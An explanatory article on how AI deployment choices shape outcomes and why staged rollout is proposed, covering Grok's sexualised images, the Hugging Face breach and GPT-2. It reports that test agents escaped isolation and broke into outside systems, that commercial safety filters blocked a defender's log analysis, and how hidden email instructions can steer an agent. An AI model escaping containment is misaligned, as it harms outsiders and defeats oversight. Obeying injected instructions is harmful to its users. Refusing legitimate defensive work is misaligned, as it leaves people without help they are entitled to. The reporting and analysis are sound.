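# Deploying AI systems: how deployment choices shape outcomes and why staged rollout is proposed

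## What a deployment decision involves

An organisation deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system when it puts the system to practical use, such as when a company opens a chatbot to the public or a hospital starts using software to flag suspicious scans. Someone in the organisation has to decide who gets the system, in what form, how fast, how to monitor it, and how to withdraw it if it fails. Many of the factors in these decisions are not technical, such as whether anyone will notice a mistake and whether that person has the authority to switch the system off.

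Deployment is a late stage in building an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with more than 100 independent experts on its writing team, divides the work into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring and updating a system in use. During training, one of the stages in between, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through a neural network and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. The result is a model, a file that does nothing until someone runs it. To make a system, the developer joins one or more models to other components, such as a chat interface, a filter for harmful content or a connection to the web. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on models such as GPT-5.

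These stages overlap. Developers keep fine-tuning a model (training it further, on narrower data) after release, so the version in use in June may differ from the one approved in March. An update that greatly expands a model's abilities, for instance by adding video to a text model or connecting it to live databases, is a new deployment decision. In *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, the Partnership on AI advises developers to renew their governance process for such updates.

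### Internal deployment and release

Release, which makes a system or its weights available to people outside the developer, is only one kind of deployment. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the system for real work, often before release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reserve the term "internal deployment" for systems available only inside the developing organisation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this excludes models that customers can also use but that do sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training data or running safety evaluations. The wider definition is more useful because models continue to do internal work after release.

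Using an AI system inside the company that built it is already a real deployment. Kwon and Casper point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give them permissions that no customer gets, such as permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Outsiders have no user reports or press coverage from which to learn about this use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) forecasts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them. If that is right, outsiders will usually be unable to check the first decision to deploy such a system.

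Laws use different terms for deployment and define them differently. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on the largest models, uses "deploy" for making a model available to a third party and deals separately with a developer's extensive internal use (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Under that definition, a company can truthfully say it has not "deployed" a model that hundreds of its engineers use every day. The European Union's AI Act uses the phrase "putting into service", which covers both supply to a deployer for first use and supply for the provider's own use (European Commission, *Article 3*).

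### The people on either side of the decision

The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. They may be the same company. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool is a deployer, and the doctors who work with the tool are its users. In the EU Act, the developer is usually called the "provider", and the definition of "deployer" excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes.

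A third party is someone affected by a system who did not build, deploy or choose to use it, such as a job applicant whose CV a screening program ranks. (SB 53 uses the term differently, for any outsider who receives a model, including customers.) Several other parties can stand between the developer and a third party. The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a checklist for developers, lists model adapters, hosting services and application developers, any of whom may alter a model or control access to it.

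The length of the chain matters because knowledge and control end up with different people. The hospital knows the wards where nurses use the model, but only the developer, who may know nothing about those wards, can retrain it. The patient may be the first to learn that something has gone wrong, and often has no obvious person to tell.

### Why "deploy or not" is too coarse a question

Two organisations can both decide to deploy an AI system and then do almost entirely different things. The choices below are separate, at least in principle, and the example settings illustrate how widely they can vary.

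| Choice | A narrow setting | A wide setting |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the system | Fifty named testers | Anyone with an internet connection |
| Interface | A chat window on the developer's site | Weights to download |
| Permissions and tools | Text replies only | Sending email, running code, spending money |
| Pace | A thousand new accounts a week | Everyone on the same day |
| Monitoring | Staff examine samples of use and every complaint | None |
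| Reversibility | The developer can restore the old version within minutes | Nobody can call back the copies |

Who can use a model depends on cost and ease of use as well as on what the developer releases. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates what a developer makes available from what people can use in practice. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but the paper estimates that running it on local hardware takes at least eight specialised chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers. The release therefore changes little for a small university group. With an easy chat interface, the same model would reach millions of people, including some with bad intentions and no technical skill.

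How a developer provides access to a system affects much of what the developer can do later. With structured access, the developer keeps the weights, which are the model's parameters, and offers the system's capabilities through an interface it controls. This may be a website or an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. With open weights, the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. Several arrangements fall between the two. Solaiman and colleagues note that an API lets a developer check who users are, limit how much they use and block them. Being able to see what users do also raises worries about surveillance, particularly where they type in confidential material.

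Permissions deserve as much attention as the number of users. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as a web browser or an email account, with little human help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates agent failures as riskier than those of other systems because people have less chance to step in before harm occurs. Giving ten trusted employees an agent that can delete a company's records may be more dangerous than giving a million strangers a program that only returns text.

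The main alternative to releasing a system to everyone at once is a staged rollout, in which the organisation releases it to successively larger or less restricted groups. A gate is the decision point between stages, where the organisation requires stated evidence before it widens access. Developers stage releases mainly because some faults appear only in use. OpenAI uses the broader term "iterative deployment" for releasing successive systems early and using what it learns to make later ones safer.

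A gate is of little use without post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and examining evidence of how a system behaves and what it causes once in use. Much of this monitoring aims to estimate prevalence, which is how often a behaviour or harm occurs as a share of conversations, users or cases.

Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, lists measures short of shutting a model down: restricting particular users, limiting how often they can call the model, removing features, and prohibiting certain uses. Rollback means replacing the deployed version with an earlier one, or withdrawing it. Under the definitions in European law that the European Commission publishes, "withdrawal" stops further supply, while "recall" aims to get back or disable the systems that deployers already have.

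All these measures require the developer to keep control of the model, and they get harder to use over time. Once a clinic or an emergency service relies on a system for its daily work, switching it off causes harm too. *Deployment Corrections* predicts that this problem will grow with adoption.

### One model as a chat window, an agent and a download

Suppose a company has trained a language model and is considering three ways to offer it, with exactly the same weights in each.

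In the chat window, a person types a question and gets text back. The text may contain a wrong drug dose or a persuasive letter for a fraudster. Someone has to act on it before it has any effect, which leaves some chance of catching the error, though people tend to trust automated output without much scrutiny. When the company learns of a problem, it can close the fraudster's account, filter the topic, or restore the previous version for everyone at once, but it can't retrieve the letter or undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed.

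Now the company gives the model access to a customer's email, so that it can search, write, send and delete messages. An error can now take effect before anyone reads the model's output. For example, the agent may send a confidential file to the wrong address. An attacker can now also send the customer a message containing hidden instructions, which the agent may carry out when it processes the inbox. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* warns that the impact is higher where a system is connected to valuable data or actions.

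Engineers may never fully prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model reads. Programmers largely dealt with SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands separate from data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model has no such separation, because it treats everything as text from which to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Blocking bad customers won't help much, since the attacker doesn't need an account. Tighter permissions will help. For example, the company can let the agent draft messages but require the customer to press "send". If something goes wrong, the company can cut off the agent's access in minutes, but it can't undo emails already sent, and the people who received them never chose to deal with an AI system.

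The third option is to publish the weights. The company then has no accounts to close and no record of how people use the model. A user can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals and share the altered copy. Users can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data sometimes has this effect. The company can publish a corrected version, but it reaches only those who install it. Publishing the weights is also irreversible, while a company that keeps them private can still publish them later.

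That is a strong reason for care, but not a general case against open weights. Tse and colleagues also list benefits of openness, including independent audits, adaptation to neglected languages, and on-site use where sensitive data must not leave the premises. A hospital that runs its own copy also gains some reversibility, because it can keep or restore a version it trusts, whereas an API provider may change the model without notice. The size of the danger depends on the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones and links powerful open-weight models to many incidents of misuse. But the largest open models require so much computing power and expertise that Tse and colleagues think well-resourced actors account for most of the risk from them.

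So the company might reasonably open the chat window to everyone, let the agent read email but not send it, and keep the weights private. It might publish the weights of a much weaker model with little worry.

### Misuse, malfunction and ordinary use at scale

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It uses "systemic risks" for those that result from widespread deployment, whereas the EU AI Act ties the term to the most capable general-purpose models. The categories are useful to a deployer because each kind of risk has different remedies.

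In misuse, someone uses the system for a harmful purpose, as with the fraudster's letter, and the system itself may work perfectly. The natural responses are to restrict access, refuse certain requests and detect suspicious patterns. The EU AI Act also uses a broader concept, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers predictable human behaviour outside the system's intended purpose, even without malice. For example, if a provider intended a general chatbot only for drafting letters, a tired nurse asking it for a drug dose would count.

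A malfunction is a failure that nobody wanted, such as an invented fact, faulty code or a misdirected email. To limit malfunctions, the deployer needs testing, narrower tasks and human checks. Even rare malfunctions happen often in a large service. If a fault occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations and the service handles ten million conversations a day, the fault will occur in about 100 of them daily.

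Harm from ordinary use is harder to see because there may be no faulty output to find. If every job applicant used a chatbot to write a cover letter, each letter could be honest and better than the applicant's own draft, yet employers would no longer learn much from letters, and applicants who write well would lose an advantage. Effects on employment and on people's habits of thinking may also arise without faulty output. Detecting them requires comparing groups of people over time, since reviewing individual conversations won't reveal them. A rollback by one company won't do much if its competitors offer the same service.

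A case can fit more than one of these categories. Prompt injection is an attack, but it succeeds because of a weakness in the system, and a deployer who treats it only as misuse may put all their effort into screening customers rather than addressing that weakness.

Deployers do best to start by working out who could gain from the system and who could be harmed, and then asking whether releasing it in stages would expose those harms in time. Next, they estimate how the system will behave and choose who gets access and in what form. They can then try it where people will use it, if possible in a silent trial (or shadow mode), which means running it on live cases without letting its output affect them. After that, they set the size and length of each stage and the evidence required at each gate. Once people are using the system, deployers monitor it and decide at each gate whether to widen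 access, keep it as it is or withdraw it. They should plan for rollback before the first stage, even though they may not need it until the last.

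## Working out who could be harmed and who benefits

Before choosing who gets a system, a deployer needs to know whom it could affect, and a table with one row for each group is a good way to find out. Each row lists the likely harm, how large it would be, whether the group agreed to the risk, whether its members could tell that the system had harmed them, and what they could do about it. The example below is for an invented product, an AI agent that searches the web for information about job applicants, ranks them for an employer and writes to them.

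| Group | Likely harm | Size | Consented? | Can they detect it? | Can they obtain redress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users (recruiters) | Time lost on bad rankings, good candidates missed | Small for each, moderate in total | Yes, the employer signed a contract | Partly: they meet the people they hire, never those they reject | Refund or cancellation |
| People the system judges (applicants) | A job lost through an error or a biased ranking | Large for each, perhaps thousands of people | In form only, if refusing means not applying | Hardly ever, since a fair rejection looks the same | In some countries on paper, but evidence is hard to get |
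| Other third parties (an applicant's namesake, owners of websites the agent visits) | Private facts sent to a stranger, a site disrupted | Usually small, occasionally severe | No | Seldom | Only if they can trace the agent to the company |
| Competitors (rival vendors) | Lost customers, pressure to cut their own testing | Moderate | No | Yes | None, if the competition is fair |
| The public | Many employers reject the same people for the same bad reason | Small for each, possibly large in total | No | Only through research across many employers | Through regulators and legislation |

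Applicants are also third parties, but they have their own row because the employer has their names and could tell them about the system. The people in the row below are harder to think of because nobody involved has met them. They won't appear on a customer list, so it works better to trace the system's inputs and outputs: whose photographs and records it processes, who receives what it writes, and whose computers it can reach.

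The deployer should then go through the same rows for benefits. The employer saves time, and an applicant with an unusual CV may get an interview that a hurried recruiter would not have offered. The deployer should not add up the harms and benefits too early. If recruiters save ten thousand hours and fifty applicants wrongly lose a job, the total may look positive even though those fifty applicants got nothing in return.

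### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the people who decided to incur it. Externalities can distort a developer's decision to release a system. Let *H* be the total expected harm from the system, and let *s* be the fraction of it that the developer bears through refunds, lost customers, fines and damages. Let *b* be the developer's own benefit and *B* the total benefit to everyone, including the developer. A developer that considers only its own gains and losses releases the system when *b* is greater than *sH*. It can therefore release a system even when *B* is less than *H*, which leaves society worse off.

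Suppose releasing an AI system has an expected harm of $100 million, of which the developer bears 5%. The developer expects to earn $10 million, and users would gain another $20 million. The total gain of $30 million is far less than the expected harm. But the developer's earnings exceed its own $5 million share of that harm, so it could choose to release the system without being reckless or misinformed.

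The formula also covers the opposite mistake. If the developer keeps a fraction *f* of the total benefit, it releases when *fB* > *sH*, or in other words when *B*/*H* > *s*/*f*. Society gains when *B*/*H* > 1. The two conditions agree only if *s* equals *f*, which means that the developer bears the same share of the harm as it keeps of the benefit. In the example *f* is a third and *s* is a twentieth, so the developer would go ahead once benefits reached 15% of harms. A developer that kept 5% of the benefits but paid for half the harm would hold back until benefits were ten times as large as harms, and people would go without many useful systems. (Profit that the developer merely takes from a rival should count as a loss in the rival's row, or the total benefit will be too high.)

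The last two columns of the table largely determine *s*. A developer pays for harm only if someone notices it, traces it to the developer and recovers the loss. If half the victims notice, 40% of those can trace the cause, and they recover half of what they lost, the developer pays for only 10% of the harm. Damage to its reputation adds something to the developer's losses, mainly when the harm reaches the news. Users can also take their business elsewhere, which outsiders can't do.

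### Grok and the people in the photographs

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok's public account on X in large numbers to alter photographs of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. The account posted the results publicly. This gave the users the images they wanted but harmed the people in the photographs, many of whom had never used Grok.

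Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). For the article, the *New York Times* ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and another to identify sexual images, and then checked a selection by hand. It estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

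The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, reached a higher figure by a different method, using AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them (65%) were sexualised, which the Center scaled up to about 3 million out of 4.6 million. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which gives an estimate of about 23,000 in total. Because that count is small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, without allowing for classification mistakes.

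Two smaller studies had similar results. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh watched the account for 24 hours and counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour. That is about 160,000 a day, close to the average of 200,000 that the *Times* estimate implies.

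The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million differ partly because the Center included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither figure measures the number of victims, since one woman may appear in hundreds of images and some people will have asked for pictures of themselves. The estimates still show that the account produced sexualised images on a very large scale within days, which a deployer would have needed to know.

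On 8 January X limited image creation by the Grok account to people who pay for certain premium features, which sharply cut the volume of images. A University of Oxford commentary objected that this seemed to treat non-consensual sexual images as a premium service. On 14 January X stopped the account from producing images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that the account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website.

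That gap affects the "can they detect it" column. A woman could come across a public post and demand that X delete it, as one did on 5 January, but she has almost no chance of finding a picture that a stranger makes privately in the app. Outside researchers can't make up for this if the platform keeps them out, and Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, accuses X of blocking his organisation's research into such images.

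Regulators acted quickly at first, opening investigations in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). British law requires a platform to update its risk assessment before any significant change to its service, and Ofcom is examining whether X complied. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases ask a court to cut off payments, advertising or access to the site.

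Nine months later, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional decision. In October 2026 it said that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now determine whether X had complied. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that by then xAI, renamed SpaceXAI, had stopped British users of the standalone chatbot from generating or viewing pornographic content. It also cites an earlier Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented. A fine would not by itself compensate the people in the images.

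Ordinary foresight was enough to predict all of this. The person in a photograph uploaded to an image editor is often not the user, so anyone who traced the inputs before launch would have listed that person among those who could be harmed.

### Hugging Face and harm before release

A system can also harm outsiders before its developer has released it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could solve cybersecurity problems in what was supposed to be an isolated environment. Agents got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people. About 700 agents took part, led by an unreleased research prototype, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

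Hugging Face, the victim, discovered the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face detected it through its own monitoring and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had reached its data. One of OpenAI's internal tools raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were the intruders, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

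OpenAI had earlier chances to learn this. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an internal team saw models under test reaching the open internet, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff working around the clock to close the security hole, rebuild machines and replace stolen credentials, with help from outside forensic specialists. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download, though it was still checking whether the intruder had reached data belonging to customers or partners. The experiment also created a small amount of work for users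 who had never heard of it, because the company advised them to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to notice the breach, since it had security staff and its own AI tools for spotting intrusions. Other organisations may have had neither. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into other outside parties' systems. OpenAI says it has notified the affected organisations, so some may have depended on the company responsible to tell them.

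The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the experimental model as one that OpenAI "released", but OpenAI had not offered it to anyone, so a review held just before release would have come too late. Developers should draw up the table before testing any system that can act on other people's computers, and include the owners of any machine it could reach if the isolation failed.

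### Counting who is harmed

Records of past harm could help fill in the table. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the parties harmed in each case. Because the catalogue is built largely from news reports, sorting its entries by victim would largely measure which harms get reported, not which groups suffer most often.

The Grok and Hugging Face cases show the limits of incident catalogues. A catalogue may file millions of sexualised images under a single incident, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many people were affected. It also can't include incidents that nobody outside the company has heard about. OpenAI told California's Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state complains that the company has withheld details of the full set. Journalists also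 favour famous companies and victims they can name or picture. An applicant who never learns why an employer rejected her won't appear in a catalogue.

Incident databases also don't record how many times a system was used. Ten reported errors could come from a thousand uses or a billion, so nobody can calculate prevalence from the reports alone. The databases can therefore help a deployer find rows it has forgotten, but they are poor for filling in the "size" column. Random samples of actual use, like the Center's 20,000 images, are much better for that.

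### Making the developer pay

Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm, is the standard way to raise *s*. Developers who expect to pay for damage have a reason to prevent it, even when the victims are strangers. Developers also usually know more than a court or a regulator about which precautions would work, so it makes sense to let them choose the precautions and make them pay for any harm that results.

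In practice, victims face the obstacles in the last two columns of the table. They may not know that they were harmed or by whom, and a loss of a few hundred dollars is rarely worth a lawsuit. A public authority can sue on behalf of all of them. California is attempting this in a suit that its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents.

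The suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that businesses and members of the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments, which is a legal version of the externality argument. The nuisance claim also repeats the comparison of *B* with *H*, since the state argues that the potential harm of unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

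California is seeking court orders that change how OpenAI works, the return of money or property gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the penalty at $2,500 per violation, against each defendant. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. With two named defendants, 80 violations would cost $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A million misled users would cost $5 billion if each counted as a violation. Surrendering the profits could matter more, because it reduces *b* directly.

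These remedies could deter a company, but none of them compensates Hugging Face for its clean-up. Hugging Face would probably have to bring its own claim to recover its costs.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to steps the company has taken since July, including publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in the same week OpenAI named four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards from within.

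The first part of the reply is a weak defence, since Hugging Face's costs are the same whether or not other laboratories run similar risks. It is stronger as a point about incentives, because if one company pays and its careless rivals don't, those rivals gain an advantage, though a ruling against OpenAI would also warn them. The outside evaluators are a better answer, because with access to a laboratory they may catch harms that people without access can't, but they don't settle who pays for past damage.

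The case is at an early stage, and no court has ruled on any of it. The two sides disagree about basic facts, including how much OpenAI has told investigators. The California Attorney General accuses the company of stonewalling, while OpenAI describes its efforts as extensive and transparent.

Most of the other suits against OpenAI concern people who used its products. At least eight states had already sued over harm that ChatGPT allegedly does to its users, including children. The Florida Attorney General, for instance, accuses the company of putting speed to market ahead of user safety. A suit by British Columbia is closer to California's because the victims were outsiders. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), British Columbia claims that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried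 out a school shooting. But the harm in that case depended on a user's own decision, which usually makes it harder to hold a developer responsible.

### The harm of withholding a useful system

Withholding a system, or blocking some of its uses, can also harm people. The people harmed this way belong in the table, and they face worse versions of the difficulties other victims face. A patient whose cancer a better tool would have caught doesn't know the tool exists, and generally can't sue a company for not releasing it.

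Hugging Face faced a small version of this during the intrusion. To work out what the attackers had done, its staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with open weights, and ran it on their own machines. With AI, they did in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Still, the filters hindered a company during an emergency, and a firm without the hardware to run a large model might have had no good alternative.

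OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, make a broader case for release. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), they argue that wide distribution is safer because it lets more of the world help build defences. They compare this with cars, which became safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people went on driving. The argument has some merit, since defenders can't prepare for systems they have never seen. But the comparison leaves out insurance, which many countries require drivers to carry so that other people don't have to pay for a driver's mistakes. The argument is also about release, so it does little to address the harm to Hugging Face, which came from a system that OpenAI was still testing.

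A deployer can roughly estimate the effects of a delay. Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that would catch 20 cancers a month that its doctors now miss, but would also lead to three needless operations a month. Waiting six months would avoid 18 needless operations and leave 120 cancers undetected for longer. The wait is worthwhile only if the hospital uses the time to look for faults that could do much more damage than the known ones, and has a reasonable chance of finding them. The hospital could also offer the tool to some patients sooner, but it would then have to decide who should come first.

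## The argument for releasing in stages, and when it fails

A staged rollout is a compromise between releasing a system and holding it back. The best-known early example in AI is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but did not publish in full until November.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs before it stopped making sense. OpenAI built four versions with different numbers of parameters, and the larger ones generally wrote more convincingly. It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February, then versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

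Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain the company's reasons. They feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email and mass-produce abusive posts. The gaps between releases gave them time to study each version and apply what they learned to decisions about the larger ones. They also wanted to give other researchers time to work on countermeasures, and the public time to become a little more suspicious of what it reads.

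OpenAI staged this release by capability rather than by audience. Anyone could download the smallest version from the start. Because the company published the weights, it could never take a version back, so at each stage it could only decide whether to release the next larger one.

Four outside groups studied GPT-2, some under a legal agreement that allowed only non-commercial research and some through a secure interface to the larger versions. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how well statistical methods could detect GPT-2's text after fine-tuning. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had continued from the opening of a real *New York Times* article. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from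 the two larger versions about 75% of the time, close to the real articles. A follow-up without hand-picking found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones, which suggested that releasing the largest version would add relatively little danger from believable fake news.

Less comfortingly, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and got text consistent with each ideology. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise. OpenAI's simple detector identified text from the smallest version of GPT-2 with 88% accuracy and from the largest with only 74%, where guessing would score 50%. A more elaborate detector reached about 95% on the largest version. OpenAI published that detector too, while acknowledging that it could help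 people evade detection.

OpenAI also monitored public forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing misuse but hardly anyone attempting it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the original announcement prompted much of this discussion. They acknowledge that they could not rule out misuse by governments and sophisticated criminal groups, whose activities are hard to observe. Those groups were the best able to misuse the model, and the lack of activity on public forums was weak evidence about what they were doing.

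Meanwhile, other people were rebuilding GPT-2. A student in Munich made a copy and decided not to publish it after talking to researchers, but a group at Brown University did publish a similar model. By November OpenAI no longer thought secrecy would work, since anyone motivated enough could reproduce the results. Staging a release gives a developer more time only until someone else releases an equivalent model.

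### The dispute over what GPT-2 showed

Many academic researchers thought at the time that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2, and some suspected a publicity stunt, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. The company had given selected news outlets access to a demonstration version while withholding the full model. One AI publication wrote an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model.

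Six years later, OpenAI came close to agreeing with its critics in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes two views of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, might arrive. If AGI arrives suddenly, developers can only practise for that moment by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI now holds the second view and cites it as the basis for iterative deployment. The company also values iterative deployment for giving society time to adapt and bringing people the benefits of AI.

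Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a co-author of the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting history. He said the GPT-2 decision was not based on a belief in sudden leaps. In his account, OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, so the release was itself an early case of iterative deployment. He also worried that if people treat past caution as a mistake, anyone who wants to delay a release will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it developers will "just keep shipping".

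The 2019 report supports Brundage's account of the history. It justifies staging by the risk of misuse and the need for time to study it, and it describes using findings from small versions to decide about large ones. OpenAI is right that little visible misuse followed, but this doesn't show that the caution was a mistake, because a precaution against a danger with a one-in-five chance of occurring will look unnecessary four times out of five.

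The blogger thezvi similarly defends the 2019 decision in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, arguing that the fears look silly only in hindsight. He also credits OpenAI with keeping the ability to turn the model off while it tested those fears, but OpenAI could do so only for the versions it had not yet published.

Other critics object to iterative deployment itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful capabilities before developers have dealt with them. He called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public" and said no other industry could do it. Drug companies do test their products on people in stages, but their subjects volunteer and outsiders approve the plan. The comparison therefore supports a narrower complaint, that nobody asks third parties for their consent to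 an AI rollout. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, saw iterative deployment as an excuse for skipping proper tests in isolation before release.

### Four reasons for staging

The case for staging combines several reasons, and a rollout can succeed on one of them while failing on the others.

A deployer may release a system to a small group first, to learn from that group before deciding whether to release it more widely. This works only if faults appear in the small group, someone notices them, and the deployer is willing to stop the rollout. If the deployer would expand the release regardless, what it learns can't affect the decision.

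Releasing in stages also limits the damage of a mistake. If a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice, it's better for a thousand people to receive it than a million. But if the deployer learns nothing from the first thousand users, the rest will get the same advice when the release expands.

A staged release can give society time to adapt even if the developer learns nothing from it. Teachers can change their exams and newspapers can change how they check photographs, provided they know what is coming. A secret trial inside the company gives them no time to do this, however much the developer learns. OpenAI's public announcement of GPT-2 warned people, but it also gave some of them ideas for misusing such models.

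Releasing a model in stages gives people time to build defences, but the time helps only if they use it. In May 2019 OpenAI published text generated by all four versions of GPT-2 so that researchers could train detectors before the two largest were released. Attackers can use the time too, so a developer who wants to help defenders would do best to give them access first.

These aims can require releasing the system to different groups first. Starting with security specialists is a good way to build defences, but it's a poor way to learn how an ordinary patient will misread a chatbot's advice.

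### A two-period example

Suppose a company has a system that is either good or bad, and it puts the chance that the system is bad at 20%. At full scale, a good system yields a net benefit of 10 in each period and a bad one a net loss of 50. There are two periods, and both benefits and losses are proportional to the share of people who have the system. (A single total hides who bears the losses, as it did with the recruiters and the applicants.)

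If the company releases the system to everyone and can't withdraw it, the expected value is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 = −4. If it can withdraw a bad system after one period, the expected value rises to 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 50 = 6.

Now suppose it starts with 5% of users, finds out for certain whether the system is bad, and releases it to everyone only if it is good. The first period is worth 0.05 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50) = −0.1 and the second is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, for a total of 7.9. The table compares these results with those of the same plans for a system with only a 5% chance of being bad.

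| Plan | 20% chance of a bad system | 5% chance of a bad system |
|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 0 |
| Full release, impossible to undo | −4 | 14 |
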